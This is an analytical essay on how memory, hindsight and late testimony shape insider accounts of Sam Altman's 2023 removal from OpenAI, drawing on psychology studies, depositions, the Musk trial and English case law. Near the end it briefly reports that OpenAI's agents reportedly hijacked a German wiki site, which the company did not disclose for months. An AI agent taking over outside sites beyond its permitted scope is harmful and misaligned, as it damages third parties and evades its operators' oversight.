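High confidence may also be limited to dramatic events. In another study of the same attacks, Talarico and Rubin found that people forgot ordinary events from that week at a similar rate over 32 weeks, but became less confident about them. Confidence may therefore be a better guide to accuracy when an insider describes a routine meeting than when they describe the weekend OpenAI's board removed Altman.

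### Details picked up later

People also add details to their memories from things they hear and read afterwards. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 32% of the first group remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 14% of the second, although the film showed none. A reporter or lawyer who asks when an executive "betrayed" the board could change a memory in the same way.

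Conversation between witnesses can have a similar effect. In an experiment published in 2003 by Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan, pairs of people thought they had watched the same video of an event. Each had seen it from a different angle, which showed some details that their partner couldn't see. After the pairs discussed the event, 71% of the witnesses reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner.

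Later information can also improve a memory. The September 11 surveys asked where President Bush had been during the attacks. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which shows him in a Florida classroom, was released shortly before the third survey. Among people who saw the film, correct answers rose from 60% in the second survey to 91% in the third. They also rose among people who hadn't seen it, from 54% to 71%, probably because the press discussed the scene widely.

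The film happened to be right about Bush's location. If it had been wrong, many viewers would presumably have remembered the wrong place just as firmly. Psychologists call it source confusion when people lose track of where information came from, and Roese and Vohs list it among the causes of hindsight bias.

Former OpenAI staff have had many chances to pick up details in this way. By 2026, someone describing Altman's removal has probably discussed it with colleagues, and may have read two books and extracts from a deposition about it. Sutskever testified that he had discussed his deposition only with his lawyers, which reduces the risk from conversation but not from anything he had read.

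### Executives and founders

Executives' memories of their own companies are a closer comparison than memories of public tragedies. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases the later account did not match the earlier one. Golden thought the errors might come from faulty memory or from a wish to make past behaviour look better.

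Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the situation was "not so dire" if researchers use a reliable measure. A vague question produces mismatches even when nobody has forgotten anything. Suppose that 30% of executives would describe their strategy differently if asked twice in the same week. Much of the 58% would then come from the question's vagueness, and only the rest from forgetting or self-flattery.

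Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* that Miller and colleagues had left out important aspects of the original study. The exact figure remains in doubt, so it is safer to treat 58% as a rough upper limit on how often executives misremember their strategy. Even half that rate would be troubling for Musk's case, in which witnesses had to explain what they had planned more than eight years earlier.

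In a 2009 study, Gavin Cassar and Justin Craig found that people whose attempts to start a business had failed remembered giving their ventures a lower chance of success than they had given while they were still trying. A safety researcher who leaves a lab disillusioned could similarly remember joining with more doubts than he or she really had.

There is less research on ordinary employees. In *Making sense of organizational change*, Gover and Duxbury interviewed 26 hospital employees at three points during a reorganisation, so they could compare what people thought at the time with their later accounts. The sample is small, but a hospital being reorganised is much more like an AI lab than a classroom where students make forecasts about Nixon's trips.

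None of these studies tested people who work at AI labs. Lab staff may do better than students because they know the subject and often have old messages to consult. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affects the size of hindsight bias. Lab staff may also do worse, because many have money, friendships or a public reputation tied to one version of events.

Some of the most important claims at the labs also have no outcome yet. An employee who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% in 2023 still can't know whether one will happen, so the shift index can't be calculated for that estimate. The employee's current beliefs may still distort their memory of the number, but that wouldn't be hindsight bias in the strict sense. Hindsight bias is a much more plausible cause of error in accounts of a finished event, such as Altman's removal and return.

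### Wording, dates and gist

The September 11 surveys also tested memory of facts about the attacks themselves. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the 202 people who answered all four surveys.

| Time after the attacks | Crash sites | Number of planes | Names of the airlines | Bush's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 95 | 95 | 88 | 90 |
| 11 months | 94 | 89 | 75 | 60 |
| 35 months | 90 | 86 | 59 | 85 |
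| 119 months | 89 | 88 | 56 | 83 |

People remembered the facts that almost every retelling includes, and when they got one wrong, they usually corrected it by the next survey. They forgot the airlines, which few retellings mention. For an insider, the often-repeated facts would be that a board dismissed its chief executive on a Friday and reinstated him within a week. Thousands of people remember those facts and can correct anyone who gets them wrong, but nobody is likely to correct a mistake about which director phoned first.

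Participants still remembered the order of events well after ten years, scoring 89 out of 100. But Hirst and colleagues pointed out that people could infer much of the order, since a plane must hit a tower before the tower falls. It is harder to infer whether an executive learned of a safety problem before or after approving a launch, and the whole accusation may depend on that order.

Several of the mistakes people made about their own circumstances may have been errors of timing. In the first week, one participant wrote about hearing the news in the office, but in later surveys remembered standing in the street. The participant may have been in both places at different times that day. An insider could similarly describe a real argument accurately but place it in the wrong meeting or month.

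Watergate provided a good test of an insider's memory for exact words. John Dean, who had been Nixon's White House counsel, testified to the Senate in June 1973 about conversations with the president, including one from the previous September. A few weeks later the public learned that Nixon had recorded them. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts and found that Dean got much of the wording wrong and made his own part more central than it was. But Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up and was taking part in it.

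Dean was describing a meeting from only nine months earlier, in far more detail than most witnesses attempt, and some people called him a human tape recorder. An AI lab insider who quotes a remark from three years ago without notes is unlikely to do better. The substance of the remark may still be right, especially if the subject came up in many conversations, as the cover-up did in Dean's.

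## One event told at different dates: the removal of Sam Altman

Neisser could test John Dean's memory because Nixon had taped their conversations. No such recording of OpenAI's directors has surfaced, but insiders have repeatedly described Sam Altman's removal in November 2023, some within hours and some two and a half years later. Memos and text messages from the time also became public through Musk's lawsuit, so readers can check parts of the later accounts against them.

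### The board's one sentence

The board gave its reason on 17 November in an announcement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). After "a deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. Four directors had made the decision: Sutskever, who was also chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so fear for their shares can't explain why they said so little.

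Reporters published accounts of the firing within hours. Tsai (2023) quotes a story from The Information that linked it to arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting that day, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the removal amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Gruber (2023) quotes The New York Times' account of the meeting, in which Sutskever denied that it was a hostile takeover and called the removal necessary to protect OpenAI's mission.

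The employees' questions are well documented because The Information had a transcript. Its explanation of the firing, a dispute about safety, was less well supported. That explanation was plausible because Sutskever helped lead a team working on the safety of future models, but most of the people involved later gave a different reason.

The board issued another statement that Sunday, saying Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It still gave no example. The next day more than 750 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within the week.

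### From December 2023 to May 2024

By December the public explanation had shifted from AI safety to Altman's treatment of people. The writer Gwern lists a Washington Post report from that period whose subtitle describes complaints by senior employees as "a major factor" in the firing. The employees had called Altman psychologically abusive. Toner's first public remarks, on 7 December, were about the aftermath. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Robison (2023) reported her claim that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

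In March 2024, the New York Times reporter Isaac (2024) named Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, as one of the critics and reported that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before the firing. In response, Murati wrote to staff on Slack that she had never gone to the board with feedback about Altman and had only replied when directors asked her for it.

The same month, OpenAI published a summary of the review it had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors as causes. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to respond.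 In its view, his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately stated the board's decision and reasons. That supports the view that the directors were honest about what they believed, but it leaves open whether Altman had misled them. The firm's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Later accounts from both camps therefore agree that the process was less careful than the announcement said.

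Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that she was most troubled by what she saw as WilmerHale's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Musk's lawyers represented her, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge.

Toner gave the first public examples in a podcast interview at the end of May 2024. One was that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, which Hetzner (2024) put in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a time-stamped list of her claims, includes three more. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given them false information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She also said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she published a research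 paper he disliked.

She had waited six months and had no shares at stake. She may have held back during the review, which lasted from December to March, but that doesn't explain why she waited another two and a half months.

Toner and McCauley also wrote an article for The Economist that May, arguing that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. They reported that senior leaders had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying" under Altman. Marcus's *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* recounts the reply in the same magazine from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the firing. They pointed out that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. But Toner's main charge was that Altman had been dishonest with the board, and WilmerHale's list of excluded causes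 doesn't cover that.

### The memo and where its contents came from

Keach Hagey's excerpt in the Wall Street Journal came out sixteen months after the firing. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey based it on dozens of interviews with insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman who blogs as thezvi, went through the excerpt's claims in *OpenAI #12*. According to one, Altman told the directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner discovered that it had approved only one. According to another, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had never said so.

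*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a more neutral summary of the excerpt, puts the Startup Fund at $175 million and includes Altman's reply that he did not benefit from it.

Hagey also offered a reason for the board's vagueness in 2023. Much of the directors' evidence had come from Murati, and they wanted to protect her as a source. They could hardly have said so at the time without exposing her. Karen Hao's book, published two months later, gave a broadly similar account, drawn partly from the same people.

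Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025 put on the record the central document, a 52-page memo he had written for the three independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also told Musk's lawyer, Molo, that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

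Sutskever remembered much less about how he came to write the memo. He thought D'Angelo had "most likely" asked for it, then said it might have been all three directors together. He could not say when. He recalled D'Angelo asking something like whether he had screenshots. Molo also asked Sutskever whether he had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Sutskever replied, "I don't remember, but it sounds within the range."

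The witness couldn't confirm the month he left his own company, which would normally make him a poor source for what he thought the year before. His memory hardly matters here, because the memo shows what he alleged in 2023. He didn't invent the charge of lying after he left, or while Musk was suing. But the memo doesn't prove that the charge was true, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, focused on how he knew.

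Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, as had other claims that Sutskever passed on to the directors without checking. He wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap and told Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from the payments company Stripe. It had not occurred to him to ask Brockman.

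In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that the directors talk to colleagues including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had done so, and he had not raised it with the other directors. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness.

Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected, and the published text contains no answer.

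The clearest case of second-hand evidence concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. In the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought the model needed approval from the company's deployment safety board. Eddy asked whether Sutskever knew if Altman had supported or opposed that review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever said, though he had thought at the time that he did. He said no new fact had changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

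Sutskever later claimed to have known less in 2023 than he thought he knew at the time, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. His answer helped OpenAI, in which he still held a large stake, but it also made him look careless in a decision that nearly broke up the company, so it is probably sincere.

Murati gave the missing first-hand evidence seven months later, in a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board, and that this was untrue, according to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. She had checked with Kwon, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* quotes her conclusion that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing", which she called a "misalignment". Kwon had also denied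 giving that advice, according to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's excerpt. The evidence for the allegation is therefore much stronger now than when the directors voted, although a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon remains possible.

### Murati before, during and after

Murati's position is harder to follow than anyone else's, because she helped bring about the firing and then helped reverse it. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field describes the documents that trace her position.

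The earliest is dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing. Murati listed complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared the list with him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people produced "chaos and churn". She also objected to hearing about his concerns from others, and asked him to come to her directly. These extracts support her deposition statement that her concerns were "completely management related". They are weaker support for the charge of deceit, which she also made in 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

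Mira Murati was interim chief executive on the weekend of the firing, and she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about half past two he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." She wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She hoped that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". Her signature was the first on the employees' letter.

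According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, the directors had not told Murati why they were firing Altman when they asked her to take over. The texts show that they had told her by the early hours of Monday. Both can be right, because the board had appointed her the previous Friday.

In bitter testimony, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and complained that she would not tell her own team how much she had influenced the directors in their talks. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process. Both accounts of the weekend could be honest, since Toner had counted on Murati's support and Murati was trying to hold the company together.

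Murati's accounts probably also reflect her interests when she gave them. She worked for Altman when she played down her role in March 2024, and she ran a competing company when the jury heard her call him deceptive. The September 2022 list predates both accounts, which makes it the best evidence that she was really unhappy with Altman's management.

### Two corrections

At Sutskever's deposition, Eddy read him sentences from Hagey's excerpt. Sutskever confirmed Hagey's statement that he was waiting for a moment when the balance of the board would allow Altman's replacement, and explained that he had needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He denied her statement that the revolt astounded him because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer", and said he had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way".

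Both sentences concern what was in Sutskever's mind, and he had not spoken to Hagey. He also told Molo that he wasn't familiar with the article, so he had probably not prepared a reply to it. His version is a little kinder to himself, since expecting staff to cheer looks more foolish than expecting them to be indifferent. He may have said something more hopeful in 2023 to a colleague who repeated it to Hagey. WilmerHale's finding that the board did not expect to destabilise the company fits either version. Without a message from that week, his sworn answer is better evidence of what he expected than Hagey's account, but only slightly, because he gave it two years after seeing how staff reacted.

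The other correction was to Sutskever's account. Press reports in November 2023 had said that OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a merger. Sutskever gave the first sworn account of it. He testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. A call with Dario and Daniela Amodei followed. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner being the most in favor. Anthropic then raised practical obstacles, which he could not name, and the talks ended.

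Toner called this part "false" in a social media post soon after the testimony became public. She wrote, "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and disputed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes the post.

The two disagree less about the call than the word "false" suggests. Sutskever had said he didn't know who made the first approach, but both possibilities he named involved Toner, and she denied that involvement. Marketing AI Institute made the disagreement look sharper by reporting that he had identified her as the person who suggested the merger, which he didn't do in the published pages.

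They do contradict each other about the directors' support. Sutskever's answers weakened as Eddy pressed him, from "a lot more supportive" to "none were unsupportive", and he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger. Directors who merely wanted to hear Anthropic out may have sounded supportive to someone who hated the idea.

Both also had motives that could have biased their accounts. Eddy had used the deposition to link Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Describing Toner as eager to hand OpenAI to a competitor would fit that link, so she had good reason to object. Sutskever had been annoyed by an article of hers in October 2023 that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point had supported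 asking her to leave the board.

At trial in May 2026 he repeated that the meeting with Anthropic took place, according to Reuters, but described himself only as "not excited" about merging with another company. Toner's post was not under oath. No public record from that weekend settles who arranged the call, though D'Angelo, McCauley or the Amodeis could settle it.

### Altman's denial and the number of witnesses

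Altman testified before the jury on 12 May 2026, a day after Sutskever. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

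That is compatible with directors having believed, wrongly but in good faith, that he was deceiving them. It is also close to what WilmerHale found. But Altman had more to lose than any other witness, and in the reported testimony he mostly denied the charge in general terms without going through the examples.

Nadella and Taylor, who had more distance from the quarrel, also testified. Nadella told the jury that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city", according to the copy of WIRED's report at askhoma.pages.dev. He wanted Altman back and had not seen the memo at the time, as far as the public accounts show. Taylor, now OpenAI's chairman, said Altman had been "forthright" with him and the rest of the board, but Taylor joined after the firing and can speak only about Altman's conduct since then.

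Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to them, misled them or deceived them. Their four accounts are only partly independent. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, Sutskever passed it to Toner and McCauley, and Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. On GPT-4 Turbo, all four accounts may originate with Murati.

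On other points the directors had first-hand knowledge. Toner knew whether the board had heard about ChatGPT in advance, and Zilis, then a director, also testified that it had not. Only McCauley knew whether she had wanted Toner to go. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes her video testimony on 7 May as halting at times. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) quotes another phrase, "toxic culture of lying", which McCauley and Toner had already used in The Economist. The repetition shows that McCauley's account was stable over two years, but it adds no second source for the complaint, which came from the same unnamed senior leaders.

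Dario Amodei's notes may be the most independent evidence, because he left OpenAI years before the firing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that his notes and Sutskever's memos together amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". But Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor, so readers would want to see the notes themselves, with their dates.

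### Six claims side by side

The insiders disagree even about who started the process. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but said "planning" was the wrong word because removing him had not been feasible until several directors left the board. At trial he added that he had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time". Each seems to date the beginning from their own first involvement, so these accounts can all be true.

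Reuters also reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, however, he said he collected the screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them. The reporters may have combined a year of thinking with a much shorter period of collecting evidence.

| Claim | Who said what, and when | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the process | Press reports named Murati (March 2024), and she denied approaching the board. Toner named Sutskever (May 2026). | Murati's complaints of September 2022 are the earliest public document, but their published extracts don't propose removal. |
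| Altman lied | The board: "not consistently candid" (November 2023). Toner: "outright lying" (May 2024). Sutskever, Murati and McCauley under oath (2025 and 2026). Altman denied it (May 2026). | The memo proves that Sutskever made the accusation in 2023. |
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Hagey (March 2025). Sutskever, second-hand (October 2025). Murati, who had asked Kwon (May 2026). | Screenshots in the memo, from Murati. |
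| Murati supplied the screenshots | Hagey (March 2025). Sutskever: "most or all" (October 2025). | The memo contains the screenshots. Their source rests on testimony. |
| Other directors favoured a merger with Anthropic | Sutskever (October 2025). Toner denied it (autumn 2025). | None public. |
| Sutskever expected staff to cheer | Hagey (March 2025). Sutskever denied it (October 2025). | None public. The employees' letter shows only how they reacted. |

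The strongest evidence added since 2023 comes from documents disclosed because of the lawsuit. No public document supports either side on the last two claims in the table, so those disputes rest only on what people have said. Readers in December 2023 knew only that unnamed senior employees had complained. Murati and Sutskever have since been named, so a reader in 2026 can consider what either of them stood to gain.

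Over time, the witnesses forgot details that nobody had written down. Sutskever remembered Toner telling the executives, in the days after the firing, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, and he thought she had put it even more bluntly. He could not remember how he had reacted. Zilis's answers at trial differed slightly from those in her deposition. She said she now recalled messages she had not recalled then because she had since read the documents many times.

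Toner's examples also came too late for the employees who could have used them most. When they signed the letter on 20 November 2023, they had only the board's general statements and some rumours to go on. By the time she described the safety approvals and the Startup Fund in public, Altman had been back in charge for six months, and she and McCauley had long since left the board.

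## What late accounts do to the public record, and how to weigh them

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter of November 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Since then, legislators, investors and state officials have also made large decisions before the relevant accounts were public. Some of the missing evidence would probably not have changed these decisions, and investors who had acted on one piece of it would have missed a very large gain.

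### Three decisions and what came out afterwards

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, follow it and submit to outside audits. In May 2024, Toner had said in general terms that Altman misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety procedures. Legislators could consider that statement when judging how well labs followed their own procedures, but the details came six months after the veto, in Hagey's account of the safety approvals for GPT-4 and a later model.

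One detail did come out in time for the vote. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists GPT-4's deployment in India among the red flags that led the board to remove Altman. In June 2024, nearly three months before the vote, Kokotajlo had told The New York Times about a test there.

More examples might have helped the bill's supporters, but Newsom's main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Evidence about one company's safety board doesn't address that objection. He signed SB 53 a year later, after both books about OpenAI had come out. But that bill was milder and built on the advice of an expert panel he had called for, so the books probably had little influence on his decision.

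On 2 October 2024, three days after the veto, OpenAI announced that investors had put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors knew about Musk's lawsuit, but unless OpenAI had privately shown them Brockman's journal, they had not seen it. They would have wanted to, because it improved Musk's chances in a case that could have cost OpenAI a great deal of money. An investor who read it and declined to invest would have avoided a real risk, but Musk lost because he sued too late, and by August 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion.

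Sutskever's memo would probably have mattered even less to investors. His testimony about it became public in early November 2025, after OpenAI's latest share sale had valued the company at $500 billion. The following March, investors valued it at $730 billion, so they either already knew about the accusations or didn't much care.

If insiders had spoken earlier, the decision most likely to have been affected is the approval of OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not oppose it. Musk's lawyers had questioned Sutskever four weeks earlier, but his testimony became public only a few days after the announcement, and Murati's not until May 2026. The attorneys general relied partly on the nonprofit's safety committee, which kept the power to halt a model's release. A former executive later swore that Altman had misreported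 whether a model needed review. That testimony was directly relevant, because such a committee depends on executives to tell it what needs review.

Attorneys general can demand documents in private, though, and may well have read the memo. Hagey had also published the allegation that March. The attorneys general may not have had Murati's first-hand account, which might have led them to set stricter rules on what executives must tell the committee, though it seems unlikely that they would have blocked the whole plan. By the trial the decision had become harder to reverse, because OpenAI had already completed the conversion that Musk was asking the court to undo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

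### One thick file and several thin ones

Nine of the fifteen entries in the earlier table of exit delays are for OpenAI, and none are for xAI or Meta. OpenAI has also been the subject of a trial with more than 20 witnesses and two long books. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman based on more than 100 interviews. Its reporters obtained over 200 pages of private documents that Dario Amodei had kept, according to the newsletter *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*. Those documents are about OpenAI, although Amodei has run Anthropic for more than five years.

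Axios reports that Musk's lawyers combined the former insiders' testimony about Altman's character with older criticism from his career. The lawyers had good reason to collect that evidence but none to find out how Google DeepMind or Anthropic handled a disputed launch, and no lawsuit has made either company's leaders testify about one.

xAI's record is thinner still. At the trial OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch quotes her as calling this her "speculative opinion", which is fair, since she had worked at only one of the two. A reader who simply counted documented failings would reach the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI has dozens and xAI has few. It is safer to compare labs on things that all of them have had to disclose, or on tests that outsiders ran on all their models.

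The difference between the public records on Anthropic and OpenAI may shrink, since Nolan reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at both companies. But California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, so the record on OpenAI may continue to grow faster.

Late accounts can also mislead readers about how a lab works now. By the time jurors heard Murati's complaint about the safety board, she, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had left OpenAI. The company had also become a for-profit and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, the job of planning for severe risks. Testimony about how executives treated the safety board in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews models in 2026. Testimony about Altman's honesty is less dated because he still runs the company.

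Recent incidents are better evidence of current practice than late accounts are. The public did not have to rely on an insider's memory to learn that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the hijacking.

### What silence is worth

The more likely people would have been to speak up about a serious problem at a lab, the more strongly their silence suggests that there was none. English judges reason similarly about missing documents. 33 Bedford Row, a barristers' chambers, explains that a judge may be able to draw an inference from a document that is "conspicuous by its absence".

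Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

chance of a problem after silence = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the chance of a problem before taking the silence into account, s is the chance that nobody speaks if there is a problem, and n is the chance that nobody speaks if there isn't. The value of n is a little below 1 because people sometimes make accusations that are wrong.

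Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a lab hid a serious problem. All the inputs here are invented. After one quiet year the sum might be

0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.24 ÷ 0.926, or about 26%

Insiders' silence for a year has barely changed the estimate. Silence for five years would be stronger evidence, because they would have had many more chances to speak.

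| Period of silence | s | n | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| One year | 0.80 | 0.98 | 26% |
| Five years | 0.30 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Five years, with strict lifelong exit contracts | 0.70 | 0.98 | 23% |

When former employees are bound by strict contracts, five years of silence is only slightly stronger evidence that nothing went wrong than one year of silence without such contracts. OpenAI's old exit agreements therefore made its former employees' silence less informative, even about things that had gone well.

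Treating each insider as a separate chance of exposure makes silence look too reassuring. If 20 people know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking within a year, the chance that all 20 stay quiet for the year is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A single year of silence would then lower the estimate to about 14%. But the 20 have the same employer and probably similar contracts, and their shares become sellable on similar dates, so whatever keeps one quiet probably keeps most of the others quiet too.

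An accusation changes the estimate much more than a year in which nobody speaks. With the first-year figures, the probability that somebody speaks is 0.20 if there is a problem and 0.02 if there isn't, so an accusation raises the chance of a problem from 30% to 81%. This result depends heavily on how rare false accusations are. If one problem-free lab in ten faced a similar accusation each year, the chance would rise to only 46%, and the reader would have to examine the account itself.

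### Judges on memory and documents

English judges have debated for more than a decade how much weight to give a remembered conversation when documents exist. The usual starting point is Gestmin v Credit Suisse, an investor's suit against the bank. In *Evidence based on recollection*, the judgment's section on memory, Leggatt (2013) thought courts had learned too little from psychology. He considered vividness and confidence poor guides to a memory's accuracy, though people rely on both. He thought memories of past beliefs were especially unreliable because people revise them to fit what they believe now.

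Preparing for a trial makes this worse. A lawyer usually drafts the statement, and the witness rereads it months later along with documents the witness may never have seen at the time. By the hearing, the witness may be remembering the paperwork rather than the events. Leggatt concluded that the judge in a commercial case should place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations. He still valued cross-examination, mainly for testing the documents and learning about a witness's motives and working habits. By this standard, the most useful part of Sutskever's deposition is where Eddy made him explain how he knew what he had written, and Sutskever's memory of the call with Anthropic is very weak evidence.

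Some judges began to treat the passage as a rule. Judge Gore, who heard a claim against a hospital trust in 2019, called this "fraught with danger". *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2019) lists his main reasons: Leggatt had not stated a legal principle, had heard no expert evidence about memory, and was deciding a commercial case.

The Court of Appeal took Gore's side in *Martin v Kogan* in October 2019. Nicholas Martin, a screenwriter, and Julia Kogan, an opera singer, had been a couple while he was working on the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*, and they disagreed about whether she was a co-author. The trial judge had followed Gestmin, relied on documents and undisputed facts, and largely ignored what Kogan said about their conversations. The appeal judges called that a serious error, since two people discussing ideas at home don't write down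 who thought of what.

The trial judge had also read some of the documents too literally. Kogan had congratulated Martin on making the script "from nothing but your own talent", and the judge counted this against her. The appeal judges thought it was plainly affectionate encouragement, since she was unlikely to remind her partner how much she had helped. The trial judge also had not mentioned a draft email in which Martin described Kogan as intimately involved in developing the main character. A different judge reheard all the evidence and found that Kogan was a joint author with a 20% share, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Martin v Kogan 2*.

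Messages between lab executives need the same care. When Murati texted Altman that weekend, there was a chance he would be her boss again within days, which could have affected what she wrote.

A document can also be wrong from the start. In the lecture *Judging Truth from Memory*, the appeal judge Popplewell (2023) points out that people notice only part of what happens at a meeting, tend to hear what they hoped to hear, and remember speaking more clearly than they did. A note written the same evening preserves these mistakes, and so does one written for a manager whose request for a record already assumed that the other side had agreed. Popplewell does not "wholly agree" with Leggatt's advice, and warns judges against deciding by the number of witnesses on each side, because one mistaken document can mislead five honest witnesses.

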